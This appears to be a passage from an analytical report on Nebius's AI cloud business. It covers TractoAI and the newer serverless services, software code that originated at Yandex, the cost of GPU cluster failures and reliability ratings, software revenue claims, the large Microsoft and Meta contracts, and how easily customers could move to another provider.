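According to Nebius, SynthLabs had previously built systems on Microsoft Azure and Lambda and found TractoAI better suited to its needs. The customer story shows that a small team could use TractoAI for a large batch of model calls and liked the result. But it has no comparison run and doesn't give the job's GPU count, duration or cost, so it can't show that the job was faster or cheaper than it would have been on Slurm. Slurm can also run many copies of a script, each on its own share of the rows, but the engineers would have had to divide the data, start the inference servers and rerun failed parts themselves, or find other tools to do it.

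### Whether Nebius still sells TractoAI

In May 2025, Nebius listed TractoAI among the solutions on its website. A later version of Tractorun, which includes an example using a container image from September 30, 2025, still directed new users to sign up at tracto.ai. No public source gives TractoAI's status in late 2026, and Nebius does not appear to have announced that it closed TractoAI, renamed it or merged it into another product.

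Nebius may quietly change TractoAI, because its newer services overlap with it and the company's priorities have moved. LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026), from October, describes Nebius as investing in more infrastructure, simpler inference and the deployment of AI agents. A team considering TractoAI should ask Nebius about the service's future before building on it. If the service closed, the team could run YTsaurus itself and keep its map functions, but it would have to manage a cluster again.

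### The newer serverless services

Nebius now has several other ways to use GPUs without setting up a cluster. The first was Token Factory, in November 2025. Bloomberg's *Nebius Releases Platform to Run Open Models, Rivaling Microsoft* (2025) reported that it lets customers use open models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek. Customers can also fine-tune models or bring their own. DataRobot, a software company that works with Nebius, describes Token Factory as a pay-per-token service, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nebius was already selling inference and fine-tuning in May 2025 under the name AI Studio.

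AI Cloud 3.5, the March 2026 release of Nebius's main platform, added serverless jobs and endpoints. A job runs a program until it finishes, for example to fine-tune a model. An endpoint keeps a program available to answer requests. Both are more general than Token Factory, because the customer supplies a program instead of just sending text to a model.

In mid-2026, Nebius added managed SkyPilot, which it runs for the customer. The service is only partly serverless, because the user still specifies the number and type of machines for each job, which SkyPilot then finds and starts. In one of SkyPilot's examples, a single command launches a training job on four nodes with four L4 GPUs each. SkyPilot also sets environment variables for distributed training, so it does much of what Tractorun does, and it works with many clouds.

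| Service | What the customer submits | What Nebius's service does |
|---|---|---|
| Soperator, for comparison | A job script for an existing cluster | Queues the job and assigns it to nodes |
| TractoAI | A table and a function, or a training program | Divides the rows or coordinates the processes |
| Token Factory | Text for a model | Returns the model's reply |
| Serverless job | A program that ends | Runs it once |
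| Serverless endpoint | A program that answers requests | Keeps it available |
| Managed SkyPilot | A program and a list of the machines it needs | Finds the machines and starts the program |

The Big-Math check would be possible on any of them, but the amount of work would differ. With Token Factory, SynthLabs would have needed its own program to send 650,000 questions, save the replies and resend failed requests. With a serverless job or SkyPilot, it would probably have had to divide the problems among machines as well. TractoAI differs mainly in that it both stores the table and can divide it. That matters little to a team that only wants to call a model or start a training run, and the newer services are simpler.

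These services may not share any code with TractoAI. Token Factory runs on Nebius's existing AI Cloud, according to Techzine's *Nebius platform focuses on scalable AI inferencing*, and SkyPilot is an independent project. It is unclear whether the serverless jobs and endpoints use any part of YTsaurus.

### Code from Yandex

Nebius and Yandex separated in 2024, but both still have products that rely on YTsaurus. Yandex Cloud sells a managed version in Russia, and by July 2026 it had also made YTsaurus a component of its Stackland product, according to Yandex Cloud's *YTsaurus*. Nanos and colleagues report that some customers worry about Nebius's Russian roots, although its staff are outside Russia.

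The Apache license lets Nebius run, change and sell YTsaurus without paying Yandex or asking permission, and Yandex can't withdraw the license from versions it has already released. Outsiders can also read the code and look for hidden weaknesses, but that would be a big undertaking, since one public copy of YTsaurus has more than 94,000 recorded changes.

The license doesn't oblige Nebius to publish its own changes, so customers can't be certain that a hosted service runs the public code. They sometimes have better evidence for software they download. The Python package index links TractoAI's Tractorun to the exact version of the public source code that produced the package, but for the company's Ray tool it points to a private repository. Users of a hosted service normally can't check the code this way and have to rely on security audits and contracts.

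Nebius' job advertisement for a *Senior Software Engineer (TractoAI)* lists improving the core of YTsaurus as part of the work, so Nebius doesn't depend entirely on Yandex to maintain it. Nebius can review changes from Yandex's engineers before using them, but the license doesn't require it to.

Customers who object to any code from Yandex would have to avoid more than TractoAI, since Nebius's storage uses YDB, which also originated at Yandex. For customers who mainly fear that someone in Russia could reach their data, the origin of the code matters less than where the servers are, who has administrator access and which governments can compel those administrators to hand over data.

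## What the software adds to rented GPUs

The same job can cost a customer different amounts at two providers that charge the same hourly price for a GPU. Hardware in large clusters fails often, and one failure usually stops the whole job while the customer keeps paying for GPUs that do no useful work. Software can shorten the interruption by finding the fault sooner and replacing the broken node automatically. If Nebius's software does this better than its rivals', its GPUs are worth more per hour, which is the main economic argument that Nebius offers more than rented hardware.

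### The cost of a failure

Goodput is the share of paid GPU time that produces useful work. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, give formulas for how much of it a failure destroys. The provider or the customer first has to notice the fault. The job loses everything since its last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. The broken node needs repair or replacement, and the job takes some time to start again. Without a spare node, every GPU in the job waits through all of this:

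GPU-hours lost per failure = GPUs in the job × (detection + half the checkpoint interval + restart + repair)

If a spare is ready in the cluster, the job restarts on it right away, and only the GPUs in the broken node wait for the repair:

GPU-hours lost per failure = GPUs in the job × (detection + half the checkpoint interval + restart) + GPUs in the broken node × repair

Suppose one training job runs on 1,024 GPUs (128 nodes) for 336 hours, saves a checkpoint every hour and has 13 failures. A fast provider detects each fault in 15 minutes and restarts the job in 10. It has a spare node ready, so only eight GPUs are missing for the 15 minutes it takes to replace the failed node. A slow provider has no spare and takes an hour to detect each fault, 15 minutes to restart the job and an hour to make the repair.

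| GPU-hours lost per failure | Fast provider | Slow provider |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 256 | 1,024 |
| Work since the last checkpoint | 512 | 512 |
| Restart | 171 | 256 |
| Repair or replacement | 2 | 1,024 |
| Total | 941 | 2,816 |
| Share of all GPU time lost in 13 failures | 3.6% | 10.6% |

At $4 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $1.38 million with either provider. The customer wastes about $49,000 of that with the fast one and $146,000 with the slow one. To offer the same value, the slow provider would have to charge about $3.71 per GPU-hour.

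Software explains only part of the gap. Faster detection, mostly from health checks, accounts for about 40% of it. More than half comes from the spare node, which requires idle hardware as well as software to swap it in. Nanos and colleagues report that experienced providers keep 2–6% of their nodes as spares. A customer of the slow provider could also rent one extra node and leave it idle, which would cut the loss from 10.6% to 6.8% but make the cluster 0.8% larger. With the fast provider, the biggest loss is the work done since the last checkpoint, and the customer controls how often checkpoints are saved. Saving one every 15 minutes would reduce the total loss from 3.6% to about 2.1%, ignoring the time it takes to write the extra checkpoints.

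The 3.6% figure also depends on the spare already being part of the customer's cluster. On a Soperator cluster with no idle worker, a job that needs all 128 nodes has to wait for the replacement. If that took 15 minutes, the loss would be 4.5%.

### How often clusters fail

The 13 failures come from a hypothetical example on Nebius's blog. To compare clusters of different sizes, engineers can use GPU-level mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total GPU-hours divided by the number of failures. In Nebius's example, it is about 26,500 GPU-hours. That would be three years of continuous use for a single GPU, but a cluster of 1,024 would have a failure about once every 26 hours.

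Nanos and colleagues compare this with Meta's training of Llama 3, in which about 16,000 GPUs had 419 failures in 1,296 hours. That is roughly 50,000 GPU-hours per failure, which the reviewers consider very high. They call Nebius's hypothetical figure "a reasonably good customer experience". Some customers with one or two thousand GPUs reported five or more failures a day for extended periods, or less than 10,000 GPU-hours per failure. These customers used clouds that SemiAnalysis rates gold or silver, its second and third tiers, so a good rating doesn't guarantee a reliable cluster.

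With the fast provider's recovery times, the 1,024-GPU job would lose 1.9% of its time at Meta's failure rate and more than 9% at an MTBF of 10,000, so preventing failures can matter as much as recovering from them. Nebius says it tests servers at the factory and again after installation, then tests the virtual platform and the finished cluster before a customer gets access. Prevention depends partly on software, but also on the hardware and on how well the data center's staff run it.

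Nebius's figure from a real cluster is far better than its hypothetical one. The company says that 3,000 GPUs ran for 56.6 hours without interruption, or 169,800 GPU-hours. Nanos and colleagues complain that providers cherry-pick reliability data this way. Nebius's home page, *The Ultimate AI Cloud*, now lists 56.6 hours as the "mean time between failures for 3,000 GPUs", but one uninterrupted run can't establish a mean.

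The run proves little, because a company that operates many clusters for months could find a stretch this long without failures even if its typical cluster were much less reliable. If failures happened at random at the rate in Nebius's example, 3,000 GPUs would have about six in 56.6 hours, and the chance of having none would be around 1 in 600. At Meta's rate, the chance would be around 1 in 30.

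The home page also gives a mean time to resolution of 12 minutes. That would support the fast recovery times in the worked example if "resolution" means the customer has a working node again.

### SemiAnalysis's cost model

In April 2026, Nanos and colleagues used their formulas to compare the full cost of a cluster across types of cloud. Besides GPU rental and lost time, they counted storage, networking, support and the hours engineers spend on setup and debugging. They found that, at equal GPU prices, gold-tier clouds cost roughly 5–15% less than silver-tier ones for large training workloads and almost the same for inference on single nodes.

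Lost time has the largest effect in their pretraining case, where one job uses 4,096 of a cluster's 5,184 GPUs. It adds 6.1% to the cost on a gold cloud and 20.9% on a silver one, and the silver cluster costs 15% more overall. However, the gold customer handles failures with TorchPass or equivalent custom code, while the silver customer restarts from checkpoints on idle spare nodes. TorchPass, a licensed product from Clockwork, moves a failing node's work to a spare. Nanos and colleagues tested it on Google's Kubernetes service, so it isn't tied to gold-tier neoclouds, and a silver customer could presumably use it too. Some of the 15% therefore comes from TorchPass rather than Nebius's own software.

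The second case is a research cluster of 2,048 GPUs with an average job size of 64. The silver cloud again costs 15% more, mainly because the model assumes that gold clouds discount storage heavily and silver ones don't. Lost time accounts for less than 1% on any of the clouds.

The inputs are also assumptions. For the research and inference cases, the model sets GPU-level MTBF at 25,000 hours for gold clouds and 15,000 for silver. It sets fault detection time at 15 minutes for gold and an hour for silver. Nanos and colleagues base these values on their own tests and customer interviews, and say they still intend to collect real failure data. The gold tier combines Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe, so the model has no separate result for Nebius. The comparison is also partly circular, because SemiAnalysis considers health checks and reliability when it assigns the tiers, so a cloud with slow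 fault detection is less likely to be rated gold.

The effect of job size is more dependable because it follows from arithmetic. A broken GPU idles 1,023 others in a 1,024-GPU job but only 63 in a 64-GPU job. With the fast provider's recovery times and Nebius's hypothetical MTBF, a cluster full of 64-GPU jobs would lose about 0.2% of its time instead of 3.6%. In single-node inference, the other nodes keep serving when one fails, so lost time adds about 0.5% to the silver cloud's cost even if a repair takes eight hours.

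Nebius plans to expand into inference, though its customers have mainly used it for training, according to LeMagIT. If most of the inference work involves models that fit on one node, quick repair will save customers very little there. Very large models that run across many nodes are an exception, because one failure can interrupt all of those nodes.

### The ClusterMAX rating

ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, is the broadest outside assessment of Nebius. Version 2.0, from November 2025, covered 84 providers and placed Nebius in Gold. Nanos and colleagues named Nebius, Oracle and Microsoft's Azure as the best in that tier. CoreWeave was the only cloud in Platinum, and Amazon and Google were in Silver. The ratings are relative to other providers and cover ten criteria, including pricing, partnerships and GPU supply, so the Gold rating doesn't measure Nebius's software alone.

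Customers interviewed by SemiAnalysis said CoreWeave was the only cloud that consistently charged a premium. Gold-tier providers generally win deals, especially when they also have the best price. SemiAnalysis also noted that Nebius often appears on GPU marketplaces as a low-cost provider. In late 2025, good software seems to have helped Nebius win customers more than it helped it charge higher prices.

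Version 2.1 added a few providers in April 2026 without retesting the rest. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* still listed version 3.0 as "coming soon". Nebius's rating therefore rests on tests that ended in September 2025, before managed Soperator had automatic repair.

### What customers pay for

Nebius's revenue figures don't separate software from hardware. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reported that the AI cloud business brought in $974 million of the company's $981 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The price of a GPU-hour on that cloud covers the chip, the electricity, the building and most of the software.

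On Nebius's Q4 2025 earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked how many customers use the company's software and how much recurring revenue it generates. Marc Boroditsky, a Nebius executive, answered that all AI cloud customers "obviously" use the AI cloud software, so Nebius has "a 100% attach rate" (Moomoo, *Nebius Q4 2025 earnings conference call*, transcript, February 2026).

An attach rate normally measures how many buyers of a main product choose to add another one. A cloud customer can't start a virtual machine without the provider's software, so by this definition practically every cloud has a rate of 100%. The share of customers who choose Soperator over plain virtual machines, or pay separately for a software service, would be more informative. Boroditsky gave neither that share nor a revenue figure. He said that Nebius was in the early stages of making money from software, but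 that the software makes the platform "sticky" and lets Nebius charge more per GPU-hour.

Prices have risen, but scarcity alone could explain that. On the same call, Nebius said its capacity had sold out two quarters in a row and was sold out again in the current one. In June 2026, a Nebius vice president told Martin and Haranas (2026), in *GPU Cloud Standout Nebius On TD Synnex Deal*, that four to five customers were lined up for every new cluster. Singh, in *Nebius powers past estimates as customers race to secure AI computing power*, attributed the company's larger contracts and higher prices that summer to booming demand for AI infrastructure. CoreWeave raised its forecasts the same week. When buyers will take almost any working GPU, a price increase is weak evidence that they value the software. A better test would be whether Nebius can charge more than similar clouds once GPUs are plentiful.

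### The largest contracts

The biggest customers probably depend least on Nebius's software. Microsoft's contract is worth $17.4 billion over five years and could grow to $19.4 billion. Morningstar's *This European AI Cloud Stock Is Up Over 300% for the Year* describes it as an agreement for GPU infrastructure capacity. Meta also has a large contract, and Nebius finished delivering the capacity for it in February 2026. Both companies have their own engineers and systems for running large clusters and are large enough to insist on bare metal.

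There appears to be no public account of how much of the software Microsoft and Meta use. They may use very little, but even a bare-metal customer may benefit from the programs that test new servers and find faulty ones. It is also unclear whether the 100% attach rate includes these two companies. On the February call, Nebius's managers often discussed the shared AI cloud separately from deals with the largest buyers.

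The answer will matter more as these contracts grow. Spread evenly, Microsoft's would bring in about $3.5 billion a year, slightly less than Nebius's total annualized third-quarter revenue of $3.9 billion. In February, Nebius expected to reach the full rate in 2027, although Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) has since reported construction delays. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026) reported four more deals averaging more than $1 billion each. If such customers mostly want machines, renting out hardware could become a larger part of Nebius's business even as its software improves.

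### Running the software in other companies' data centers

In a July 2026 plan, Nebius proposes to run its cloud platform in partners' data centers. The partner would pay for and own the building and all the hardware, including the GPUs. Nebius would supply the design and access to its supply chain, install its software and sell the capacity to customers worldwide.

Nebius would own none of the GPUs in this arrangement, so whatever it earned would have to come from its software, its expertise and its sales force. Those earnings would be stronger evidence of the software's value than the attach rate, because a partner with its own GPUs could choose another company's software or build on open-source tools. They still wouldn't isolate the value of the software, since some partners may mainly want Nebius's customers or its help in obtaining Nvidia's chips. Nebius's share of the revenue, if it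 becomes public, will show how much partners think the whole package is worth.

FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese provider, already runs Soperator without such a deal. Nanos and colleagues found its cluster well configured, with some of the best monitoring dashboards they had seen. They also found slow storage and a serious security flaw, because incorrect InfiniBand settings let them see every other customer's network connections. Soperator works outside Nebius's cloud, but a competitor that downloads it still has to supply a secure network and fast storage.

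### How easily a customer could leave

Nebius promises "No lock-in. No egress tax". Egress means moving data out of a cloud, and many providers charge for it. Open-source parts make much of Nebius's promise credible. Slurm job scripts should work on another provider's Slurm cluster after changes to file paths and partition names. Containers can run on any Kubernetes service, but the customer would have to set up node groups, networks and storage again. Programs that use Nebius's object storage should also move easily, because most clouds support the S3 interface.

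Moving off Soperator's shared root filesystem takes more work. After a year, it may contain hundreds of libraries that users installed by hand, perhaps without a record of the versions. A team that moves to Slinky would have to work out which libraries it needs and put them in a container image. The team could avoid this by running Soperator on another company's Kubernetes cluster, as FPT does, but would lose automatic replacement of broken nodes.

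Large datasets are slow to move even when the transfer is free. At a steady 100 gigabits per second, 10 petabytes would take more than nine days, and the customer would pay for storage in both places during the move.

Contracts probably do more than the software to keep customers. On the February call, Nebius said the average contract for new cloud customers had grown 50% longer and more customers were willing to pay in advance for future capacity. A customer with a year of payments left can't save much by leaving, even if its code is easy to move. It would also need to find available GPUs elsewhere while supply is short.

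Nebius tells partners that customers are not locked in, and tells investors that customers tend to stay. Both can be true if customers stay because the service works well. But a rival with equally reliable clusters and a lower price could then win them over when their contracts end.
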